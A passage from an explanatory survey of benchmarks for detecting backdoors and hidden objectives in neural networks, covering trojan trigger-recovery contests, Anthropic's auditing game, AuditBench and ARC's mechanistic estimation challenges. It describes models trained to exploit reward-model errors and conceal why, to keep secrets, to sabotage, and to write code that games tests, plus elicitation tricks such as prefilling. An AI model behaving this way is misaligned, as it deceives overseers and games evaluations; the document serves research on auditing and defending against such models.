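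The NeurIPS measures also stayed in use after the contest. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can solve research problems, includes a later competition on models that write computer code. Entrants practise on a model with five known trigger-target pairs, then search another model for tens of secret triggers that produce various kinds of malicious code. They know the targets, and each guess at a trigger can be at most ten tokens long.

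### Jane Street's dormant models

In all the trigger-recovery tasks above, entrants knew what the trojan would make the network do. In February 2026 Jane Street, the trading firm that had earlier published the hand-built network, set a task without giving entrants this information. It trained trojans into three language models and asked people to find a way of prompting each one that "causes dramatically different behavior". It also provided a smaller model to practise on.

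Entrants soon worked out that the three main models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download the weights, but few could afford to run the models, so Jane Street let them send prompts to its own copies and read the activations, within daily limits.

Jane Street published the results after the contest. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by the entrant tushard, reports that about 15 people solved the practice model and three solved model 1. Nobody fully identified the trojans in models 2 and 3.

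Jane Street intended the practice model to recite the golden ratio in words when given the first 15 digits of pi, but it often did so when a prompt merely mentioned pi.

Two entrants describe finding the golden ratio by comparing weights. They identified the practice model as a modified version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose weights are public, and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. They then exaggerated the difference:

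W(α) = W₀ + α(W₁ − W₀)

Here W₀ is the original weights and W₁ the modified ones. Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the practice model. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, saladino93 reports that the model began to recite the golden ratio consistently when α was around 5, and produced gibberish at 10. The recitation revealed the planted behaviour before he knew the trigger, and he then tried prompts about other famous constants.

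Amplifying the large models would have cost him too much. He spent most of a month on prompts and activations without success, and turned to the weights on the last day. His method for model 1 had four steps:

1. Subtract the original DeepSeek-V3 weights to find what the training changed. The changes were all in the attention layers.
2. Find the main directions of the change in each layer.
3. List the tokens whose vectors lie closest to these directions. In several early layers, many of them contained the letter O, sometimes with a full stop.
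4. Give these tokens to a language model, Google's Gemini, and ask it for patterns.

He tried small grids of Os and full stops as prompts. Model 1 treated each grid as a board in Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die by fixed rules, and worked out the next position. Model 2 only described the shape. Jane Street later confirmed that the trigger was a Game of Life board.

This is probably the clearest case in these contests of someone finding a trigger from a network's internals. He did not need to know the output beforehand, and most of the clue came from the weights. But he did not explain how the model plays the game, the same method failed on the other two models, and he had the original model for comparison.

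### Convincing wrong answers

Many entrants found strange behaviour that Jane Street had not planted. The false positives listed in the firm's update included unexpected German text from model 3 and answers that resembled jailbreaks.

In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya, who later summarised the results, claimed to have found a family of triggers for model 1. When he put a harmless line about the date or time before a programming task, the model wrote code that checked passwords without protecting them. Without the line, the code protected them. The effect persisted across repeated runs and disappeared when he changed small details. He was confident that the triggers were real, but later accepted that they weren't the ones Jane Street had planted.

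zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes a more elaborate search. He and a friend first looked for odd outputs that each model might be hiding, then used gradients to find strings that produced them. For model 1, they settled on endless repetition of the fragment "ODE".

They also ran two controls. The search worked much worse when they looked for one model's supposed output in another model, and it found no reliable strings in the original DeepSeek-V3. These results made it more likely that the behaviour came from Jane Street's training, but could not show that Jane Street had intended it, because training can have side effects that differ from model to model. The two friends said they were unsure of their answers, especially for models 1 and 2.

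In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) claimed to have solved all three models, but this contradicts the results that tushard relayed. Without an answer key, readers would have had little basis for choosing between several detailed, incompatible solutions.

The password result also shows a limitation of the answer key. The contest counted it as a false positive, but if the model really writes insecure code because of a harmless remark about the date, its developers would want to know, even if nobody planted the fault.

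### Detection without recovery

The largest body of results comes from TrojAI, a US government research programme that ran many rounds of trojan detection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes "trigger inversion", which repeatedly generates patterns to push a suspicious model towards a target output and tests how well they work. These methods performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. In an April 2024 round with language models, two teams achieved an AUC of 1.00, meaning their detectors ranked every trojaned model as more suspicious than every clean one.

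Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. The report warns that the method may work poorly on more complex triggers, several triggers for one target, and triggers that look like ordinary data. A high AUC shows only that a detector can pick out the trojaned models, so the pattern it found may be quite unlike the trigger.

A smaller contest in July 2026 was designed to exploit this gap. Its organisers published seven small language models, one with a hidden trigger, and offered a bounty that would reach $51,200 for recovering the trigger. In *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, they claim that every published scanner they could run on a language model missed the trojan, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the trojaned one. They chose both the trojan and the scanners, so independent tests would be more convincing. There is no confirmed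 report that anyone claimed the bounty.

### From planted trojans to natural failures

These contests matter for safety mainly if a method that finds planted trojans would also find faults nobody planted. Casper and colleagues argue reasonably that it might, since ordinary test sets don't reveal trojans or unknown natural faults, and finding either requires identifying the unusual feature that causes it. Their natural-feature trojans are especially similar to natural faults. A network that learns to classify any image containing a fork as a cicada has made much the same kind of association as an ordinary network that learns to connect forks with food.

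But the contests made the search easier. Training tends to create a very strong link between a trigger and its output, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that finding trojans may therefore be much easier than finding real faults. The image competition also gave entrants the target class. Someone checking an ordinary classifier would have to search all 1,000 classes and then decide which of the many associations were faults. When Jane Street withheld the output, only three people solved any of the large models, although the models' size and the limits on access must also have made the task harder.

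Entrants also had the advantage of clean networks for comparison. This is realistic for faults introduced by fine-tuning, since an auditor can compare a fine-tuned language model with its original version. The comparison won't reveal a fault that was already in the original, because both models share it. Faults also don't always involve a trigger, since a model may have a hidden objective that influences its behaviour on many inputs.

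Casper and colleagues, who organised the image competition, agree that not all real faults resemble trojans and call the benchmark "a basic sanity check". This is a good reply to the complaint that trojans are too easy, because a tool that can't find an easy fault is unlikely to find a harder one of the same kind. The benchmark paper is more cautious, expressing doubt that even failure is strong evidence against a tool. Some trojans, such as the style trojans, may be unusually hard for people to recognise, and a tool that misses them could still find other faults.

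Some evidence also comes from weaknesses that nobody planted. In the benchmark paper, SNAFUE automatically reproduced examples of attacks that earlier researchers had found by hand, in which pasting one natural image into another makes a classifier give a particular wrong answer. This was still easier than searching for an unknown fault, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

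A future contest could remove this advantage. The setter could collect faults that users have found in a released model, keep them secret, and ask entrants to find them without telling them the wrong outputs. This would be a more realistic test, but the setter's list would never be complete. If an entrant reported a fault that wasn't on it, as with the insecure passwords, the judge would have to investigate the report instead of marking it wrong.

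## Audits of language models with hidden objectives

In an auditing game, one team trains a language model with a hidden objective, and other teams investigate the model and report what they think the objective is. Unlike a trojan, a hidden objective can influence a model's answers to many ordinary questions, so the investigating teams may see its effects repeatedly without knowing what connects them.

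*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) described a game of this kind at Anthropic. Nanda said such games seemed to be one of the best ways so far to test how useful different techniques are.

### Training a model to please its graders

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, the reward model, learns to imitate people's ratings, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot could learn to exploit those mistakes instead of giving good answers.

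The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even a recipe for an omelette. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the training of the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had three parts:

1. The researchers generated documents that looked like blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts and described the 52 mistakes as real. Training on these documents taught the model about the mistakes but didn't make it exploit them.
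2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the mistakes.
3. Alongside this, they trained it never to admit the reason for its behaviour. Without this step, it readily said that it wanted a high score.

The model also exploited mistakes that the second step had left out. The only thing the 52 behaviours have in common is that, according to the documents, reward models rate them highly. This is good evidence that the model had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly rate highly, and not just 47 separate habits.

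### Three winners out of four

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team could not see the data. After an open-ended investigation, each team was told about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team then had to submit an explanation of the root cause and a list of the model's other bad behaviours with the same cause. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviours to errors in reward models and identify all 52.

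Three teams succeeded, and the team without the training data failed. One researcher on the best-performing team found the crucial documents after 90 minutes.

The teams got some clues just by questioning the model. They noticed odd answers, such as a sushi recipe with chocolate, and the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also tried prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. When the start looked like private notes about what to leave out, the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

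Each winning team made its breakthrough when it found the small part of the training data that described the mistakes. The team could then read the full list in the documents or prompt the model for all its information on the subject.

Training data was clearly valuable in this game, but the result is weak evidence about which methods are best in general. Only four teams took part, with different people and different levels of access, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance. A real model's training data also may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model.

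### What the sparse autoencoders added

The best-performing team found the documents with a sparse autoencoder. They gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One was most active on training documents about the mistakes of reward models.

The researchers could have found the documents without looking inside the model. When they used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, it found the documents just as well, because the sentence and the documents both discuss unwanted behaviour in AI systems. Before trying this, the researchers thought they had extracted knowledge that the model was concealing.

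Sparse autoencoders did better than searching the training data when the researchers started from a strange answer, such as an omelette recipe that included chocolate. Searching the data for the recipe only finds other recipes, but the features active while the model writes it include some about reward models' mistakes. Turning these features on and off confirmed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

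This is an advantage over searching the text, because it connects a behaviour to its cause. However, the comparison comes from a follow-up study in which the researchers already knew the answer. An auditor who didn't might have overlooked those features among the many about cooking.

The training may also have made the secret easier to extract. In the discussion under Anthropic's summary, Marks acknowledged that the model wrote about the mistakes in 2.4% of its outputs when given an empty prompt. He called this an artefact and expected the rate to be about zero if the documents had been part of the model's original training.

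### Agents play the same game

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for large experiments. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three language-model agents meant to help with both problems.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden objective from the 2025 game by using chat, training data and interpretability tools | Succeeded in 13% of single runs, and 42% of the time when another process combined the findings of many runs |
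| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour that a researcher names | Distinguished models with and without the behaviour in 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | Hold many conversations and look for any worrying behaviour | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

Combining runs helped because the investigator often fixated on an early hypothesis. Extra attempts alone would account for a large improvement, since with a 13% success rate per run, at least one of four independent runs would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43). With many runs, recognising a correct answer is harder than producing one.

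Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to the investigator agent's wins. But the researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so its results may not carry over to other models. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, so a tool may be more or less useful to a person than to an agent. With the red-teaming agent, a person still had to review many suspicious conversations.

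A commenter had asked for a public version of the game. Later in 2025, Anthropic rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, and released it with its training data. Automated questioning did not uncover the new version's objective either.

### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, released models with simpler secrets. The models use a piece of information in their answers but deny knowing it when asked.

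| Family | The secret | What the auditor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold", that the model gives hints about but never says | One guess at the word |
| Secret Side Constraint | An instruction in the prompt, written in a code called Base64, that the model follows but won't disclose | Five guesses at the instruction |
| User Gender | The user's gender, which the model assumes when it gives advice | One guess between two options |

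The auditor was a smaller language model, which was given a single exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one technique. The black-box techniques included prefilling the secret-keeping model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and making it write the user's next message, where its training in secrecy might not apply. The main white-box techniques were sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would make most likely if that layer were the last.

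When the auditor's prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions and the user's gender. White-box techniques also did better than giving the auditor only the exchange, but by a smaller margin. No technique worked well on the Taboo models, although prefilling did better when combined with a request for the word in another language.

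Cywiński and colleagues give a plausible reason why the white-box techniques did worse. A model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so its activations during the refusal may contain no trace of the secret. On ordinary questions, where the model needed the secret to answer, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders usually helped the auditor significantly. The same techniques gave no benefit on the original models, so the useful information came from the fine-tuning. The exception was Llama, which could already decode some Base64.

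These results apply to a weak auditor that judges from one exchange. The researchers acknowledge that a person or a capable model might uncover the secrets in a longer conversation, without any special technique.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a much larger set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to conceal it.

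To plant a behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which it had occurred. According to their announcement, the confession rate was about 9% for models trained on conversations and 51% for those trained on documents.

The researchers reduced confessions by training the models to imitate answers that revealed nothing. A stronger method, KTO, also penalised confessions and lowered confession rates to about 1% and 2%.

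The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten predictions, and another language model decided whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 set-ups. These are some of the overall success rates:

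| Additional tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Any of the first three without the helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

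In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. The helper model writes many varied inputs for a tool, runs them all and returns the results to the agent. Without the helper model, the agent didn't use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs where it could have.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering towards honesty did harm because it often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads. The other white-box set-ups used sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, a second kind of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

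How much the five white-box tools helped depended on the training. The following table shows their average effect, in percentage points, compared with chat alone:

| How the behaviour got into the model | Trained to imitate concealment | Also penalised for confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | Less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

The gains and losses almost cancel out. Much of the loss comes from steering towards honesty. The other four tools average roughly 3 points above chat alone, still far below the gain of 16 to 23 points from the best black-box tools.

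The black-box techniques went from useless to best in the benchmark when the helper model did the repetitive work, which also shows how much a result depends on the way a tool presents its information. Better presentation might improve the white-box tools too, though the researchers had already put considerable effort into filtering those tools' outputs.

### When evidence doesn't lead to an answer

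One model had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. The autoencoder clearly helped, but the agent succeeded more often with activation oracles (14 runs) and with prefilling with a helper (15 runs). Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools on this model and 11 others, so all these scores may be inflated.

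Another model wrote code that would pass a particular set of tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed directly relevant features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the behaviour.

This supports Casper's view that finding the right hypothesis is the hard part. It also means researchers can't judge an auditing tool only by whether its output contains a clue, because the auditor still has to recognise the clue and think of a way to test it.

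Black-box tools sometimes give the agent a hypothesis almost directly. One hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. But when a black-box tool had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training data had included such users. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

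### What counts as finding the objective

A solver only has to name the secret or behaviour, and in the 2025 game also its cause. As in the trojan contests, the solver doesn't have to give a mechanistic explanation.

The audits also differ in how they grade wrong or vague answers. In AuditBench, an agent can succeed even if nine of its ten predictions are wrong. This is reasonable for measuring whether a tool helps an agent find the right answer, but someone auditing a real product would have to investigate all ten. The original Llama model also had quirks of its own, so the agent could report a real fault and get no credit.

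*Distill to Detect* (2026) runs AuditBench's agent on models with a hidden preference, with 30 sessions per model. A report succeeds only if it names the preference, such as owls or Fanta, so "The model seems biased" counts as a failure. But the agent is told beforehand to look for a preference, which removes part of the search.

Developers have also begun using agents to audit models that have no deliberately planted objective. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated tasks designed to tempt them into sabotage. Such a rate can't show how much the audit missed, because there is no known set of problems to check the findings against.

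Models deliberately trained to misbehave can provide some evidence of how well audits work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the auditing methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The test was easy, however, because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage.

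### Readable traces of narrow training

The main objection to all these tests is that planted objectives may be much easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant an objective by fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of text about one narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this fine-tuning changes the model's activations even on unrelated text.

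They studied 33 fine-tuned models, most of which had learned false facts from documents. They gave each model and its original version the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text and compared the activations in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. If h′ⱼ is the fine-tuned model's activation at token j and hⱼ is the original's, then the trace is

δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ) over all the samples

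The researchers converted this vector into words and also added it to the model's activations to amplify its effect. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, the vector produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the response mentioned cats.

They then gave these results to an agent running GPT-5, which had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. The description generally had to identify the broad subject to get a 2, and it needed details to get a higher grade.

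| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Traces | None | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% reflects a lenient standard, because an agent could get a 2 by saying that a model had learned about baking cakes without naming any of its false beliefs. Still, it is remarkable that the agent could usually identify the subject without asking the model any questions.

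Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by making cake-related text more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned models' activations along the trace with the original model's values. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested also became better at predicting ordinary text, as the explanation implies. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

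White-box access was much better than chat in this experiment, whereas black-box tools did better in AuditBench. The two results are compatible because Minder's agent could compare each model with its original, while the AuditBench tools examined only the fine-tuned model. The black-box agent it was compared with also had no helper to generate many unusual inputs. The objection is therefore a reason to be more doubtful of white-box successes, but it can't explain why white-box tools did poorly in AuditBench.

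### Diluting the training data

The simplest remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten on the subject weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially one small Llama model. Minder and colleagues still recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

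Cywiński and colleagues adopted this remedy for their Taboo and User Gender models, training them on ten times as much unrelated chat as data about the secret. They report that leaving out the unrelated chat in an earlier version had made white-box techniques unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. This strongly supports the objection, because a ranking of methods on a public test set had depended partly on an incidental detail of training.

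Other researchers have since found that mixing isn't enough to make the tests reliable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The team, which included Heimersheim, one of the solvers of Casper's challenges, used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method.

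White-box tools still found some quirks much more easily than others. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model, so auditors can't correct for unrealistic training by subtracting a fixed amount from a tool's score.

Two methods were more consistent. In the first, the researchers altered some examples in the model's original training data and repeated that stage of training, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else. This often made the quirk harder to find. In the second, they trained a new model on answers from a model that already had the quirk. The new model was usually far harder to interpret than the original.

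### Damaged models

Fine-tuning can also make a planted behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that researchers usually check that the behaviour is present but seldom check what else the training changed. They examined a released set of models that follow a secret rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. On a scale where the original model scores 100%, these models scored 86% for chat quality and 47% for how natural their reasoning looked.

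They also reanalysed 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A white-box tool could therefore fail on a test model for reasons that wouldn't apply to a model with its general knowledge intact. The correlation doesn't prove that losing knowledge makes a quirk harder to detect, since the 19 models have only three quirks among them and differ in other ways.

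Wang and colleagues recommend DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, over training it to imitate examples. They then move the weights part of the way back towards the original by multiplying the change from fine-tuning by a number between 0 and 1. A lower number preserves more of the original model but weakens the planted behaviour. A solver of Jane Street's practice model instead multiplied the change by around 5 to exaggerate a trojan. An auditor who has the original weights could presumably amplify the change here too, so scaling it down makes a test model more realistic but doesn't necessarily hide anything.

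They also advise against arbitrarily mixing in chat data, which seems to contradict Minder's advice. Part of their evidence is that models from *The Model Organism Lottery* trained with added chat data became worse at chatting. Szablewski and colleagues discovered after their experiments that this data contained many duplicates, which may explain some of the damage. The quality of the added data probably matters as much as the amount.

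Planting an objective by repeating a stage of the original training probably best imitates how a model acquires one by accident. This method requires the developer's training data, which is public for OLMo, the model family that Szablewski and colleagues used, but not for most leading models. The model they used had only about a billion parameters, so nobody yet knows whether objectives planted this way would be equally hard to find in a model the size of those in AuditBench.

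## Scoring an explanation by the number it predicts

An auditor can name a model's hidden objective without explaining how the model computes anything. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, has proposed a way to score explanations of the computation. The solver uses the explanation to estimate a number about the network, such as its accuracy, rather than swapping activations as in causal scrubbing. The judge then checks how good the estimate is.

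ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, presents this idea along with a collection of networks that have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a "mechanistic estimate" of the network's loss. The solver produces this estimate by reasoning from the network's structure instead of running it on examples and generalising from the results. The worked cases estimate accuracy, which is closely related to loss.

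A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, someone could estimate its accuracy at 10% without ever looking at its weights. ARC therefore grades these estimates in two ways.

### Squared error and surprise

One yardstick is the squared error of the estimate for a given amount of computation. The baseline is random sampling, which means running the network on N random inputs and counting the correct answers. If the true accuracy is p, the expected squared error of sampling is

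p(1 − p)/N

If a network is right 95.3% of the time, estimating its accuracy by testing it on 1,000 inputs gives a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points, and 100,000 inputs give about 0.07. A mechanistic estimate does well if it is at least as accurate with the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic procedure can always do this, given suitable advice about the network.

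This scoring method avoids a loophole in causal scrubbing, where a solver can score 100% by treating the whole network as a single node. Here, that solver could only run the network on samples, so they could do no better than the baseline.

ARC's other yardstick, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much of the network's performance still looks like a coincidence. A yes-or-no check that could have gone either way costs 1 bit. Finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2,048 costs 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The sum is

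total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term covers the checks that the explanation relies on. The second covers how surprising the true accuracy still is, given the estimate. ARC calls this "full understanding" when their total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. Roughly, a complete explanation shouldn't depend on more coincidences than training put into the network.

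### A network with ten parameters

ARC has spent most of its time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second-largest. The smallest has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand. Call its neurons h₁ and h₂, which both start at 0. When the network reads a number x, it updates them together:

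new h₁ = ReLU(x − h₁ + h₂)

new h₂ = ReLU(−x + h₁ − h₂)

As in Jane Street's puzzle, ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. At the end, position 0 gets the score h₁ − h₂ and position 1 gets h₂ − h₁, and the higher score wins. For the inputs 0.5 and 2:

| Number read | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ReLU(0.5) = 0.5 | ReLU(−0.5) = 0 |
| 2 | ReLU(2 − 0.5 + 0) = 1.5 | ReLU(−2 + 0.5 − 0) = 0 |

The scores are 1.5 and −1.5, so the network correctly picks position 0.

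Algebra covers every other input. After the network reads the first number, x₀, the difference h₁ − h₂ is always x₀. After it reads the second, h₁ is ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and h₂ is ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so the score for position 0 is x₁ − x₀. This is positive exactly when x₀ is the smaller number. It follows, without running the network, that its accuracy must be 100%.

The trained network has a similar structure but slightly uneven weights, and it gets about one in 13,000 inputs wrong. To explain this error rate, ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. In four of the wedges, knowing whether a₀ or a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, and there a₀ and a₁ agree to within about 1 part in 2,048.

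Mistakes can only happen in the thin slivers between that line and the line where the network's scores are tied. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, which favours no direction from the origin, so the error rate is the slivers' share of a full circle:

1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

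| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether 4 of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four wedges | 4 bits |
| That a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal in two wedges | 22 bits |

ARC considers the network fully understood because training probably had to make those numbers nearly equal, so 40 bits is plausibly how much optimisation took place. ARC judged that amount instead of measuring it, which is the weak point of surprise accounting. The size of the weights gives only a loose upper limit, since ten 32-bit weights would allow 320 bits.

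### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region separately soon becomes impossible because the number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth. The next network ARC analysed has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries between the network's parts to avoid checking each region, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It believes it "more-or-less" understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it was for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is 99.99% accurate.

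The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC does not understand it. It did find what five of the neurons approximately compute, starting with a pair that tracks the largest number so far. If M is the largest number before the network reads x, then

ReLU(x − M) = max(x, M) − M

which is the amount by which x raises the maximum. Neuron 4 computes this amount, and neuron 2 stores the previous maximum, so their sum is the current maximum.

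Three more neurons compute a maximum and subtract the latest number from it. Neuron 7 includes every number so far, neuron 6 leaves out the second most recent, and neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent. If the network has read 1, 4, 2 and 3, neuron 7 has the value 4 − 3 = 1. Neuron 6 leaves out the 2 and also has the value 1. Neuron 1 leaves out the 4, so its maximum falls to 3 and its value is 0. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used ten such features in a hand-built network with 22 neurons that was 99% accurate.

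The other 11 neurons are harder to interpret because most of them have many strong connections. ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network or tracked the errors in its approximations. So it has a partial description and no adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

ARC's open challenge is to design a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Because a single good estimate could be luck, the method has to work on average over copies of the network with noise added to the weights, or over networks trained from different random starting points. ARC says it would consider success on most of its larger networks a major research breakthrough.

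Sampling is a hard baseline to beat because the network takes so little compute to run. One input takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand inputs take about 3 million, which a laptop can do in well under a second. An explanation has to be more accurate than the estimate from those samples.

Several readers tried. One found that four neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest and how long ago the largest appeared. Other comments on ARC's post describe the network's state as moving along a spiral, with the angle indicating the position. One commenter asked in reply whether the argument could become an accuracy estimate, which would require deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them. The most advanced attempt then produced code that calculates the final state from the two largest numbers alone.

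In the same attempt, the network was 100% accurate when the eight numbers outside the top two were set to zero, so its mistakes depend on those eight. An account based only on the top two can describe how the network gets answers right, but it can't predict the error rate.

### Anthropic's attempt on handwritten digits

Anthropic had already reported a similar failure with somewhat larger networks. Its *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), a collection of informal research notes, describes an attempt to understand ordinary networks that recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST. The researchers knew of no mechanistic account of how even very simple networks do this. In a network without a hidden layer, each pixel counts as evidence for or against each digit, but adding one hidden layer produces neurons that look inscrutable.

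The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on networks with one to three layers and 16 to 64 neurons per layer. Many of the features looked like templates for particular ways of drawing a digit, and a "0" template made the network more likely to answer "0". But the researchers could not show that these were the network's real features rather than clusters of similar images. To reproduce the activations accurately, they needed either about as many features as images or many features active at once. They had expected the problem to be easier than language models, but it was harder than they thought, and they moved on to language models.

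Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had explained an MNIST network the year before, but that network sorted images by their similarity to a single picture. Recognising ten digits in many handwriting styles may not have such a short description. There has been no clear breakthrough on small networks since. Two years after the notes, ARC still thought the field was not close to fully understanding networks with a few hundred parameters. It complained that researchers with ambitious aims had worked too little on fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partially understanding very complex ones.

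### Estimation without training

In May 2026 ARC moved to networks with random weights, which have no learned behaviour. It launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions. Contestants predict the networks' average outputs.

The long-term purpose is safety. ARC would like to know, for instance, whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testing might not reveal this, because the system might recognise the tests and sampling can miss rare behaviour. A million random inputs will almost certainly miss a failure that happens on one input in a billion. ARC hopes to develop estimation methods on random networks and then adapt them to each step of training. This may not work, because training creates the structure that makes a network useful or dangerous, and a method that works without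 that structure might fail when it is present.

Contestants receive the weights of an MLP whose inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution. They must estimate the average activation of each neuron in the last layer over that distribution. AIcrowd calculates the reference answers with about 15,000 times as much sampling as the contest's budget allows.

The first layer has an exact answer. A neuron with weights w receives a normally distributed total with a standard deviation of ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, so its average activation after ReLU is

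‖w‖/√(2π)

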